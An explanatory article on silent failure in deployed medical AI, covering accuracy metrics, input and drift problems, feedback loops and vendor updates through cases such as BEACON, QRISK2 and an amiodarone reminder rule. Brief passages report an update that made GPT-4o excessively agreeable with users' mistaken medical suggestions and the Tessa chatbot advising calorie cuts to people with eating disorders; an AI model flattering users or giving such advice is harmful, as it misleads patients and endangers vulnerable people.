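# Silent failure in deployed medical AI and the signals that reveal it

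## What a silent failure in clinical AI is

Clinical AI is software that learns patterns from past medical data and uses them to give a doctor or nurse a risk score, an alert, a finding on a scan, a draft note, or an answer to a question. Each of these is a recommendation in the broad sense, even a bare number. The software fails silently when its recommendations become less accurate and nothing else about them changes. They still arrive on time, in the usual place and format, and no error message appears, so nobody has a particular reason to check them.

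Sources describe silent failure in different words. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) describes "silent performance degradation", in which a model keeps producing predictions even though its inputs and outputs no longer match their clinical meaning. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns hospitals that AI tools can produce outputs that look plausible but are clinically inappropriate, and that existing safety systems may miss these errors.

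A clinical AI tool fails silently when its error rate in use rises above the rate measured before it went live and the people who rely on it don't know. A single wrong recommendation is not a silent failure. All of these tools are wrong some of the time, and a hospital that installs one accepts, or ought to have accepted, the measured error rate.

### The path of one recommendation

Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, makes a convenient example, because early treatment is critical and many hospitals use software to look for it.

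When a patient arrives in the emergency department, their vital signs, blood results and staff notes go into the electronic health record. A sepsis model reads whatever the record contains when it runs, which may well not include a blood result that is still pending. One run of the model for one patient is an inference event. The sepsis tool that Kopanitsa followed, one of four systems in use at a large healthcare organization, produced about 410,000 inference events for some 26,000 patients.

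The model converts the data into a probability, and the software shows an alert if that probability is above a threshold the hospital set in advance. The alert is the output, and most clinicians see no other part of the process.

A single software flag can prompt staff to order treatment. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's software flagged her for sepsis while he was still hearing the crew's report. The charge nurse told him to put her in a room immediately, take her vitals and begin intravenous fluids.

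Staff record the fluids and antibiotics they give, and in some hospitals the record also shows whether anyone accepted or dismissed the alert. The outcome comes last, when somebody confirms whether the patient had sepsis. That answer is the label used to judge the alert. Labels are slow to arrive. In Kopanitsa's four systems, the typical wait was one to three days for a transfer to intensive care, 3 to 14 days for a sepsis diagnosis, 7 to 30 days for a bad outcome predicted from a scan, and two to eight weeks for a diagnosis in a specialty clinic. Some labels are also ambiguous. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, point out that if an alert leads staff to prevent the event it predicted, the model's measured performance will look worse even though the alert helped.

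An error can enter at any point along this path. The clinician can't see most of the input data, and the outcome is still days or weeks away, so they have to decide based on the output alone.

### What a wrong output looks like

A wrong risk score looks like a correct one. If a patient's true risk is 30% and the screen shows 8%, a clinician can't tell from the 8% that it is wrong. Where the hospital uses a threshold, the error often produces no output at all. The patient stays off the alert list, and the screen looks the same as it does for a patient who was never in danger.

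Image readers are tools that mark findings on scans such as X-rays and CTs. They can mark a harmless shadow as a finding or miss a tumour. The radiologist has the same image and can check the result, so these errors are somewhat easier to catch than a risk score's, provided the radiologist does check. These models can become less accurate when a hospital changes its scanners or scanning protocols. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* notes that many institutions have no lasting arrangement for monitoring, so a model may stay in use after its accuracy has fallen.

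When language models write notes or answer questions, their errors appear in fluent sentences. A draft note may record a symptom the patient never mentioned, or an answer may give a dose that no guideline recommends. Poursoltan and colleagues list factual errors, omissions and unsupported statements among the things to count when reviewing generated text. Omissions are probably the hardest of these to catch, because a summary that leaves out an allergy still reads well, while a false sentence is at least there for the reader to notice.

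### Loud failures, silent failures and silent trials

In a silent failure, a clinical AI system becomes less accurate but keeps giving recommendations, and the clinician sees no sign that they have become worse. In a loud failure, the software's behaviour makes the fault obvious, as when the server crashes or the score field is blank. A loud failure can be dangerous, but the clinician knows at once that there is no recommendation and works without it. A rough test for a silent failure is whether a screenshot from today looks like one from last year even though accuracy has fallen in between.

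Researchers also use "silent" in a different, benign sense. In a silent trial, which Poursoltan and colleagues call silent deployment, a model runs on real patients in real time, but clinicians cannot see its output, so it cannot influence care. The software logs every output, and researchers later compare the outputs with what happened to the patients. This makes a silent trial one of the better ways to catch failures that would otherwise be silent.

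*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at a children's hospital in Toronto that read ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicted which ones would need surgery. It had done well on test images from its original dataset. Between August and December 2020 the team ran it silently on new patients, and it flagged all 523 kidneys, including the 387 that turned out not to need surgery. Much of the problem was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG. The model accepted the new files and returned a probability for each. If the hospital had started using the model in care, surgeons would presumably have become suspicious because it flagged everyone, so this failure might not have stayed silent for long. A smaller loss of accuracy would have been much harder to spot.

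### How to put a number on accuracy

Suppose a hospital runs a tool on 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have a certain disease. The tool flags 500 patients, 120 of whom have the disease.

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 380 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,420 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags, here 120 out of 200, or 60%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 120 out of 500, or 24%. The percentage of correct answers is of little use when a disease is rare. The tool in the table is correct for 95.4% of patients, but one that never flagged anybody would be correct for 98%.

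Suppose the tool then deteriorates. It still flags 500 patients, but only 80 of them have the disease. Sensitivity has dropped to 40% and positive predictive value to 16%, and the tool misses 40 more sick patients than before. A nurse on the ward who handles ten flags a week used to find two or three true ones and now finds one or two, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary bad week. Those 40 additional patients are among the 9,500 for whom the screen showed nothing.

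Positive predictive value also depends on which patients the hospital screens. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, tracked a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. They used the number needed to screen, which is the inverse of positive predictive value: the number of flagged patients staff must assess to find one true case (about four in the table above). The monthly median was 19 in the first year. In February 2021 the medical center began applying the model to a much broader group of patients, and the figure jumped to 136. Among the kind of patients screened originally, it stayed near 22. A fall in positive predictive value is therefore a reason to investigate, but the model itself may be no worse than before.

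Sensitivity and positive predictive value describe the tool at one threshold. Two other measures describe the scores themselves. The first, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The Toronto kidney model's AUROC fell from 0.90 on its original test images to 0.50 in the silent trial, then rose to about 0.85 after the team converted the files. The sepsis score from Epic, a vendor of medical record systems, is a less extreme and better-known case, also from an earlier generation of models. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* reports that its AUROC was 0.63 in an outside evaluation of 38,455 hospitalizations, compared with the vendor's figure of 0.76 to 0.83.

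Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 10% each, about ten of them should turn out to have the disease. A common summary is the calibration slope, which is 1 when the predictions are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. Calibration can worsen while the model still ranks patients by risk almost as well as before. During the first six months after Kopanitsa's sepsis tool went live, its AUROC, which measures ranking, barely moved, from 0.80 to 0.79, while its calibration slope fell from 0.99 to 0.86. Monitoring only the AUROC would have missed this decline, which matters to a hospital that acts on a fixed threshold because it needs the risk figures themselves to be right.

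### A precedent: the amiodarone reminder

Hospitals had silent failures well before they had machine learning, in the hand-written rules that produce reminders and alerts. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) documents a case at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

Amiodarone is a drug for irregular heart rhythm that commonly disturbs the thyroid, so the hospital wants patients who take it to have a thyroid test every year. A rule in the record system displayed a reminder if a patient had been on the drug for at least a year and had not had a thyroid test in the past year. In November 2009 the system's internal code for the drug changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the rule, so it still matched only code 40.

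At first this had no effect. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so the reminder still worked for them. Patients who started afterwards had the new code, but the rule would not have applied to them for a year. After that, the number of reminders began to fall slowly as old patients came off the drug and new ones took their place.

Adam Wright discovered the failure by accident in February 2013, while demonstrating the record system for a comparison of vendors' products. He chose the thyroid reminder as his example, and it did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital's staff traced the cause and corrected the rule the next day, after it had been failing for more than three years.

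To estimate how many reminders were missing, the team fitted a linear model to daily counts from periods when the reminder worked, adjusting for weekends and the upward trend in alerts. The model projected 33,293 reminders, but the system had produced only 23,519, so 9,774 (29%) were missing. The number of patients affected is smaller, because one patient can trigger the same reminder several times. I think the reminders that still appear also matter in any such case, because clinicians who see them regularly have good reason to believe the system works.

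By contrast, many users immediately reported a loud failure at the same hospital. After a software upgrade, the system produced about 1.24 million alerts in a period when Wright and colleagues would have expected about 381,000. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled up with suggestions for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol screening. People are much more likely to report a wrong alert than one that never came, which is a problem for hospitals that depend on complaints. Of the 29 chief medical information officers who answered the team's survey (a small, unrepresentative sample), 24 had learned of malfunctions from users and only six from reviewing reports of how the alerts performed.

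*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* describes another failure like the amiodarone rule's, in an alert that suggested smoking-cessation medication for smokers who were not yet taking any. In 2021 the US regulator approved a nasal spray for dry eyes containing varenicline, which is also used to help people quit smoking. The drug database automatically added the spray to the list of smoking-cessation drugs, so the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used it for dry eyes.

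In both cases an expert could find the mistake by comparing the rule with the drug list. A trained model usually has no such readable rule, so the same kind of fault is harder to find by inspection.

### Three signals

Because the output looks normal, a hospital has to look for other signs that it may be exposed to silent failure. Three of these are outputs without a source, low override rates and missing logs. They mainly show whether anyone could notice an error, and none of them measures accuracy directly.

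An unsourced output is a statement that a reader cannot trace to the patient's record or to a published source that supports it. It may be correct, but a clinician who wants to check it does not know where to look, and a busy one will often accept it without checking.

The override rate is the share of recommendations that clinicians reject or change. A low rate can mean that the recommendations were accurate or that clinicians did not look at them closely, as Poursoltan and colleagues observe of drafts that clinicians barely edit. People tend to accept what an automated system proposes, even against the evidence. Disagreement doesn't prove that the model was wrong, either. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of models that extracted quality measures from hospital charts, in which nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and the human reviewers were the humans' mistakes.

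An event log is a record of each inference event, with the inputs, the model version, the output, the user and what followed. A model can be accurate without one, but if it stops being accurate, nobody can reconstruct when that happened or which patients it affected. Wright and colleagues had a similar problem with a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, which had been off for 850 days. The log that staff kept by hand showed no change to the rule since 2006, and a software fault made it impossible to tell from the automatic log when or in what order the edits were made. The team had to have old backup tapes restored to find out what the rule had been.

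## How accuracy falls while the output still looks right

A risk model is in effect a formula that takes a fixed list of values, such as age, heart rate and the latest blood results, and returns a number. It returns a number for any input in the right format, even if the heart rate is another patient's or the blood result is yesterday's. The software shows an error only if a programmer wrote a check for that particular fault, and a check that rejects a heart rate of 900 will still accept a heart rate of 90 from the wrong patient.

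When data are missing, the software often fills the gap with a default, such as the patient's last known value or an average, and the calculation continues. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of why these systems degrade, lists such placeholders among the inputs that can cause a sudden failure. It notes that even one bad input can lead to a confident but wrong prediction.

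A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely continuation, whether or not the resulting sentence is true. Developers can force the answer into a fixed format, but that doesn't guarantee that the content is correct. *Design and implementation of an end-to-end AI-driven colonoscopy recall workflow at scale* (Mohapatra, Porth and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The hospital was moving to a new record system and needed to know when each of 118,181 patients should come back for a colonoscopy. A language model read the old letters and reports and returned the recall interval as a number and a unit, along with the type of document.

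In an early test, GPT-4 misread a recommended age of 45 as a colonoscopy interval of 45 years. GPT-4 Turbo, used later in the project, returned an interval of three months from a letter that mentioned a clinic visit in three months but no colonoscopy. Both answers had a valid number and a valid unit. The team caught many errors of this type by searching for intervals under six months or over ten years, which they considered implausible. But GPT-4 Turbo also returned an interval of seven years from a letter that recommended none, and this search would miss that error because seven years is within the plausible range.

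These errors were there from the start. For accuracy to fall, something has to change, and often it isn't the model.

### Broken, missing and stale inputs

Hospital data are messier than the tables developers train models on. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* (Poddar, Marwaha et al., 2024) describes connecting a model that detects deterioration on general wards. The record system held about ten variables for blood pressure, depending on how staff took the measurement and the patient's position, and two separate systems tracked where each patient was. If someone connects the model to the wrong variable, or a later software change redirects it, the model still receives a genuine blood pressure and calculates a score from it, which the clinician sees as usual.

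Another of their models predicts whether a patient with ulcerative colitis will need surgery. Current prescriptions were not available in real time, so clinicians typed them into a form. The model would presumably get worse if people filled in the form carelessly, even without a technical fault. Changes to inputs also caused the failures of the Toronto kidney model, which was given a new image format, and the amiodarone reminder, which looked for an old drug code. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends that laboratories reassess a model's claimed performance whenever an input mapping changes, even if the model itself does not.

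An input can also be correct but too old. The best-documented case is BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in the intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) used the MedLog logging protocol to record BEACON's predictions for 212 patients over 114 days.

One of BEACON's inputs is lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. Noori and colleagues took the 8,718 predictions that BEACON made in the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, and grouped them by the age of the last lactate result. When the result was less than two hours old, the mean predicted risk was 0.18. When it was more than 22 hours old, the mean was 0.01, although these patients were also within eight hours of circulatory failure.

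The likely explanation is how doctors order tests. They order a lactate measurement when a patient worries them, so in past data a recent test is associated with a sick patient, almost regardless of the result, and a long gap since the last test with a stable one. A model that learns this pattern relies partly on the doctors' concern, which works as long as they are worried about the right patients. Early-warning systems are needed most for patients who are deteriorating unnoticed, but for those patients the model shows the doctor a low and falling score, which looks like recovery.

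Some of the fall in estimated risk may be justified, because the comparison covers different moments, often in different patients, and a patient who has gone 22 hours without a lactate test probably looked healthier on other measurements too. But 1% is a very poor estimate for patients whose circulation will fail within eight hours.

BEACON's developers had anticipated the problem and tested for it by resampling their test data so that measurements came at regular intervals. They found only a minor effect. But they had labelled any time point without a lactate or a mean arterial blood pressure measurement as "ambiguous" and excluded it from both training and testing, presumably because it is hard to establish without those values whether a patient's circulation had failed. The test therefore left out the hours in which lactate results had gone stale, even though BEACON had to produce scores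 in those hours on the ward.

Staff in Bern complained that BEACON gave too many alarms just after admission. The records confirmed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, at about the same rate for patients who later developed organ failure as for those who stayed stable, and the team stopped sending doctors alerts from that hour. The fading scores, which staff had not complained about, were discovered only through the records.

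### Changed patients, equipment and practice

A model can make wrong predictions even when its inputs are complete, correct and recent, because the patients or the hospital have changed since it was trained. This is called drift, or shift, and statisticians classify it by what changes. Guan and colleagues give these definitions and examples.

| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
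|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | The chance of the outcome for given inputs | A model learned from elderly patients and now scores younger ones |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is | What patients with and without the outcome look like | An outbreak makes a rare disease common |
| Concept shift | The chance of the outcome for given inputs | The mix of inputs, in the pure case | A new guideline changes the diagnosis for the same findings |

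Real changes tend to mix the three. A new laboratory analyser is a simple example. Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, name new instruments as a cause of shifted lab values, and *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability* adds new batches of reagents, the chemicals used in laboratory tests. If the new analyser reads a kidney marker 10% higher than the old one, every patient's kidney risk score rises a little. No single score looks odd, and the doctors may well have read the laboratory's memo about the analyser without thinking of the model.

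Treatment can also reduce a model's accuracy while its output still looks right. At the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City, Noori and colleagues studied a model that predicts the progression of tetanus from pulse waves recorded by a wearable sensor. Its alerts correctly became more frequent as patients got worse, but stayed frequent as they recovered. One possible reason is that the training data contained few recovering patients, whose pulse waves look different because of magnesium treatment and weaning from the ventilator. The study included only 15 patients, so this evidence is tentative.

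Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic sepsis score at 24 hospitals in four health systems around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) triggered an alert on a given day. Three weeks after it, 1,363 of 6,634 (21%) did. The number of patients had fallen by 35%, while the number triggering an alert had risen by 43%.

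Part of the increase in the share of patients with alerts came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which kept mostly healthier patients away. But even if none of those missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen only to about 14%. The rest of the increase came from patients who were sicker, or who had an illness that resembles sepsis in the data the model uses. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so these numbers don't show how many of the additional alerts were wrong. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. The nurses might not have complained if the number of alerts had halved instead.

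Sudden changes on this scale are rare. More often, a model is wrong for a small group of patients, and the errors don't show in the overall figures. Mount Sinai, a large health system in New York, uses a model from Epic to predict which patients will miss their appointments. The task is administrative, not clinical, but errors are easy to measure because the outcome is known on the day of the appointment. Noori and colleagues analysed 2.9 million predictions for 791,319 patients between May and December 2025.

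For appointments between 17:00 and 21:59, the model predicted that 31.7% of patients would not come, and 58.5% did not. At other times of day, it overestimated the no-show rate by 5 to 13 percentage points. Evening clinics had an unusual mix of patients, with women's health making up 42.2% of evening appointments and 5.9% of the others. Evening appointments accounted for only 2,122 predictions, or 0.07% of the total. The error amounts to roughly 570 unexpected absences in eight months, which changes the overall no-show rate by about 0.02 percentage points, too little to notice on a dashboard that displays one figure for the whole health system. The model may have been this wrong about evenings from its first day rather than deteriorating, but its users had no way to tell.

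Weather had a more temporary effect. On days with heat waves, severe thunderstorms, flash floods or winter storms, the share of missed appointments rose by 5.5 percentage points on average. The AUROC fell by up to 0.084 from a baseline of 0.646, to about 0.56, which is not far above chance. The no-show score still looked the same as on any other day. A patient who reliably keeps appointments will miss one when the road is flooded, and little in the patient's history predicts that.

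Practice also changes when medical knowledge does, and a model that learned the old rules keeps applying them. Guan and colleagues call this knowledge staleness. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) found that giving a language model the new guideline only partly solves the problem. Across 1,709 revised recommendations, the main model it tested recognized 90.8% of the revisions but fully incorporated only 58.5%. Some of the remaining answers combined the old advice with the new. A doctor who sees the latest revision mentioned in such an answer has good reason to believe that the rest is up to date too. Explicit instructions to prioritize the new evidence improved the results.

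### Right order, wrong risk

A model's calibration can worsen while its AUROC stays almost the same, as happened with Kopanitsa's sepsis tool.

Suppose a model predicts the risk of kidney failure for 1,000 patients, giving 250 of them a risk of 8%, 500 a risk of 10% and 250 a risk of 12%. If the model is well calibrated, about 100 of them will develop kidney failure. The hospital treats anybody whose predicted risk is 15% or more, so it treats none of these patients. Now suppose the hospital begins to admit sicker patients, whose risk is 1.8 times as high for the same inputs. The model's scores don't change, so the hospital still treats none of them, but about 180 of every 1,000 will develop kidney failure.

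| Predicted risk | Patients | Events expected | Events that occur | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 250 | 20 | 36 | 14.4% |
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 90 | 18.0% |
| 12% | 250 | 30 | 54 | 21.6% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 180 | 18.0% |

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Before the change, 20% of the patients with the event had the lowest score, 50% the middle one and 30% the highest. After the change those shares are identical, because the risk rose by the same factor in every row. The patients without the event hardly shift either. Among these 1,000 patients the AUROC, with ties counted as half, goes from 0.542 to 0.546, so it even improves slightly. (Both figures are low because these patients are so alike. In the full population, with scores from 1% to 90%, the AUROC would be much higher, and a moderate rise in everyone's risk could leave it just as steady.)

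The change has a large effect on treatment. The 750 patients with scores of 10% or 12% now have an actual risk above 15%, the hospital's threshold for treatment, but nobody treats them because their scores are still below it. These patients have 144 of the 180 events.

A similar decline can take years. One study reviewed by Guan and colleagues followed seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years. The models' ability to rank patients stayed stable while their calibration deteriorated, partly because the condition's frequency changed and partly because its relationship to the inputs changed. A hospital can tolerate this kind of decline if it only needs a model to pick the ten sickest patients to see first.

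### Changes the vendor makes

When a hospital buys a language-model tool, the model usually runs on the vendor's servers. The tool's answers depend on the model, the standing instructions the vendor adds to each question (the prompt), the documents the software retrieves, and the filters that block or redirect some requests. A change to any of these can alter the answer to the same question. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines such changes that vendors make without telling users, and points out that the version in use may then differ from the one named in compliance documents.

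The clearest measurements are from 2023, on models that are now obsolete. Zhang (2026) notes in *Same Name, Moving Target* that "GPT-4" referred to a series of versions, and that accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions. That task has little to do with medicine, but it shows that a product's accuracy can change while its name stays the same. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which researchers gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam twice, several months apart, and it chose a different answer to 25.5% of the questions.

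Some of that 25.5% may not be due to an update, because language models often give different answers to the same question on the same day. At the University of California San Diego, a language model fills in a report on sepsis care by answering 17 questions about each patient. Noori and colleagues compared its repeated answers to the same question and found that they agreed 95.4% of the time on average. But for 36.6% of patients, the model gave conflicting answers about whether a note indicated that the patient had already left the hospital. Detecting an update therefore requires asking each question several times both before and after it.

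Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a task closer to clinical work in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*. They had GPT-4 read transcripts of follow-up calls with heart patients and decide, among other things, whether the patient had been in hospital. Its agreement with the human reference differed significantly across three test dates between 2023 and 2025. This was a research test, and no patient's care depended on it.

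How a user reaches the model also matters. In 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable in OpenAI's chat interface. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* notes that such a model would go along with a user's mistaken suggestion about a medical question, and that the problem never appeared in the programming interface (API) that software developers use. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 through standard ChatGPT, ChatGPT Health and the API, three times each, because the instructions, tools and safeguards around the same model may differ. A hospital that tests a model through the API may therefore not have tested the product its patients or doctors use.

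Users sometimes notice an update. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, a study of software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes, physicians reported that after an upgrade the drafts were more formal and no longer repeated diagnoses, and they liked the change. But they noticed mostly style and layout, which anyone can judge from the draft alone. If the drafts had begun to omit symptoms, the physicians would have had to compare them with what patients said to notice.

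Nobody seems to have published accuracy measurements from before and after a vendor updated a clinicians' language-model tool without notice. The closest documented case is Tessa, a chatbot for patients that belonged to the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. Tessa originally chose from a limited set of answers that experts had written, and the researchers who tested it had deliberately excluded generative AI. In 2022 the vendor, Cass, added a generative question-and-answer feature as part of what its chief executive called a "systems upgrade", according to the public radio station WYSU (2023).

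Tessa then began to give advice that nobody had written or reviewed. Futurism's *We were not consulted about that, and we did not authorize that* reports that it told users to cut up to 1,000 calories a day, which is dangerous for somebody with an eating disorder. The charity, NEDA, took the chatbot down. Cass maintains that the change was part of the contract, but NEDA's chief executive says the charity was never told and would not have approved it. Either way, the earlier tests of Tessa no longer applied to the chatbot that patients were using.

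In the Boston colonoscopy project, the hospital made the same kind of change itself. Mohapatra and colleagues moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo to correct the confusion between ages and intervals. They used dated versions of both models and tested the new one on cases that clinicians had already reviewed, to confirm that it was no worse at anything the old one did well.

An update can improve a model's average accuracy while making it less accurate on some cases. A model that learns from new data may lose some of what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Al-Horani and Tadesse give the example of an image reader that no longer recognizes rare tumours after retraining. Rare tumours barely affect the average score, so the new version may well score higher than the old one in the vendor's tests.

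### When the model changes its own data

When clinicians act on a model's recommendations, they change the data it later receives. In Bern, patients were more likely to have a lactate test in the four hours after a BEACON alarm than in comparable periods without one (74% compared with 60%). After adjustment for the time since the last test, the rate of testing was 1.84 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62). Doctors may have ordered the tests because of the alarm, or they may have noticed the deterioration themselves at about the same time. Noori and colleagues do not claim that the alarms caused the increase.

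If the alarms did prompt the tests, BEACON's dependence on recent results would make the problem worse. An alarm would lead to a test, and the fresh result would raise the next score and keep attention on the patient. A patient who scored low at first would trigger no alarm, so staff would have less reason to test, and the score would drop further as the last result aged. Nobody has shown that this happened to any patient in Bern, but the link between alarms and tests and the link between recent results and scores both appear in the records.

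Retraining creates a slower version of the loop. When a sepsis model flags patients, staff test and treat them more intensively, so their records gain more test results and sepsis diagnoses. Patients with the same illness whom the model missed have thinner records, and some never receive the diagnosis. The next version of the model is trained on these records. Because the earlier version helped shape them, the new model's predictions will match them fairly well, and it will also score well when evaluated on them.

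### How often accuracy falls

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) reports the often-cited finding that models degraded with age in 91% of 128 combinations of four model types and 32 datasets. Vela and colleagues trained each model on one year of data, applied it to data from a later date, and divided its error on the later data by its error at the time of training. A ratio of 1 means that the model's error has not changed since training. They repeated this test 20,000 times for each combination, using random dates.

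The 91% figure does not mean that 91% of clinical tools will degrade. Of the 32 datasets, 15 were about flight delays, 11 about share prices and two about the weather in Basel. The other four came from a hospital, but they concerned how long outpatients wait for an examination, not diagnoses or deaths. The figure also includes both mild and severe deterioration, and none of the models was retrained as it aged. A single rate for all clinical tools would probably be of little use anyway. Even within pathology, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) write in *High Time for Pathology AI* that the effectiveness of AI tools and their readiness for routine use vary with purpose and place.

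Vela and colleagues deliberately chose datasets without abrupt changes, but many models still deteriorated. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for about a year and then rapidly became worse, while a simple linear model stayed accurate. In other cases, the typical error remained small while the worst errors grew. A hospital therefore can't treat stable data or a stable average error as proof that a model is still reliable.

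Studies of actual clinical models are fewer, and their results are less dramatic. Guan and colleagues describe one that followed four models for predicting death in hospital, using 1.83 million Maryland discharge records from 2016 to 2018. The models remained effective for more than a year after training and then declined gradually. Another study found strong evidence that five models of heart surgery risk deteriorated on British data from 2012 to 2019. All of these models were older types that learned one task from one population.

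It isn't yet known whether language models drift in the same way. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues that the usual assumption of inevitable decline doesn't directly apply to them, because they weren't trained for a single clinical task or patient group. Noori and colleagues saw no sign of a shift in the data during three months of automated sepsis reporting in San Diego, though that is a short time. Sudden change may be a bigger risk for these tools than gradual decline, since a vendor can replace the whole model overnight.

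## Why undetected failure is especially dangerous in health care

Software can fail silently in any industry, as Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review that covers all fields. In many businesses the error soon becomes obvious. If a supermarket's software orders too little milk, the shelf is empty by the evening. A hospital may wait months for a comparable sign, and the treatment it gives in the meantime can remove the evidence of the error. It often doesn't examine the patients the tool passed over. Meanwhile the tool keeps scoring new patients, some of whom may suffer irreversible harm.

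These problems reinforce one another, but not every tool has all of them. A tool that decides who gets a cancer test has nearly all of them, whereas Mount Sinai's model for predicting missed appointments has hardly any, because the clinic knows by the end of the day which patients came.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

In the four systems that Kopanitsa followed, confirming an outcome typically took between one day and eight weeks. It takes much longer for tools that predict further ahead. QRISK2, for example, is a formula that estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. English general practitioners have used it to decide who should be offered cholesterol-lowering statins.

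The software company TPP built QRISK2 into SystmOne, its record system for general practices. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that the tool lacked some clinical codes and that TPP made mistakes matching others to SystmOne's codes. The fault was in ordinary software, not machine learning. When SystmOne filled in the calculator from a patient's record, the resulting risk could be somewhat too high or too low. David Geddes explained in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to the affected practices, that the problem did not affect doctors who cleared the form and typed in the history themselves.

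The scores may have been wrong since 2009, and TPP identified the error in April 2016. By then, none of the affected patients had reached the end of the ten years their score covered. Even after ten years, one patient's outcome is weak evidence of whether their score was right. If the calculator shows 8% and the true risk is 12%, about nine in ten patients will stay well whichever figure is correct. Somebody would have to pool the outcomes of hundreds of patients to detect the difference.

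The long wait only partly explains why the error lasted seven years. A correct version of the formula was available online, so a doctor could have seen the discrepancy within minutes by entering an affected patient's data into both versions. A hospital that buys a proprietary model usually has no correct version to compare it with, so the hospital relies more on patient outcomes to reveal errors.

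Some patients never get a definitive diagnosis because they move to another hospital, die of something else, or recover before anyone orders the test that would have settled it.

### Treatment that removes the evidence

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) discusses a tool that predicts which patients will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days of going home. Clinicians who trust the tool give high-risk patients a follow-up appointment after five days. Each return that an appointment prevents counts as a false alarm, so the observed positive predictive value is too low. The observed negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who stay well, is too high.

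Treatment that prevents the predicted outcome lowers a tool's observed positive predictive value, making the tool look worse than it is. If the amount of treatment then changes, it can hide a real decline in the tool. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would return to hospital if nobody did anything. Follow-up appointments prevent ten of the returns, so the hospital observes a positive predictive value of 20%. A year later the tool has deteriorated, and only 24 of every 100 flagged patients would return without follow-up. The clinic has also lost staff and no longer offers the appointments, so all 24 return and the observed value rises to 24% even though the tool has got worse.

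Treatment also complicated the repair of QRISK2. Some patients had started statins because they scored above 10%, the threshold for offering them, but the corrected calculator put them below it. The statins had lowered their cholesterol, one of the values in the formula, so nobody could tell whether the correct score before treatment would have been above or below 10%. Geddes's letter suggested that doctors explain this to patients and let them choose between staying on the drug and a trial period without it.

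Models that read images are much less vulnerable to this problem, because treatment after a scan doesn't change whether a tumour was visible on it. It is greatest for early warnings of events that staff can prevent. Statistical methods can partly correct for it, but they require either assumptions about which patients clinicians chose to treat or a trial that assigns treatment at random.

### Patients whom nobody examines

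Suppose the hospital in the earlier example, with 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have a certain disease, has three clinics of equal size, and the tool stops receiving blood results from one of them. The tool substitutes normal values for the missing results and no longer flags anyone at that clinic. It works as before at the other two.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 500 | 333 |
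| Flagged patients with the disease | 120 | 80 |
| Positive predictive value | 24% | 24% |
| Missed patients with the disease | 80 | 120 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 40% |

The hospital examines every patient the tool flags and finds, as before, that about one in four has the disease. If it checks only these patients, it sees no loss of accuracy. It can't calculate the tool's sensitivity, because nobody has examined the other 9,667 patients.

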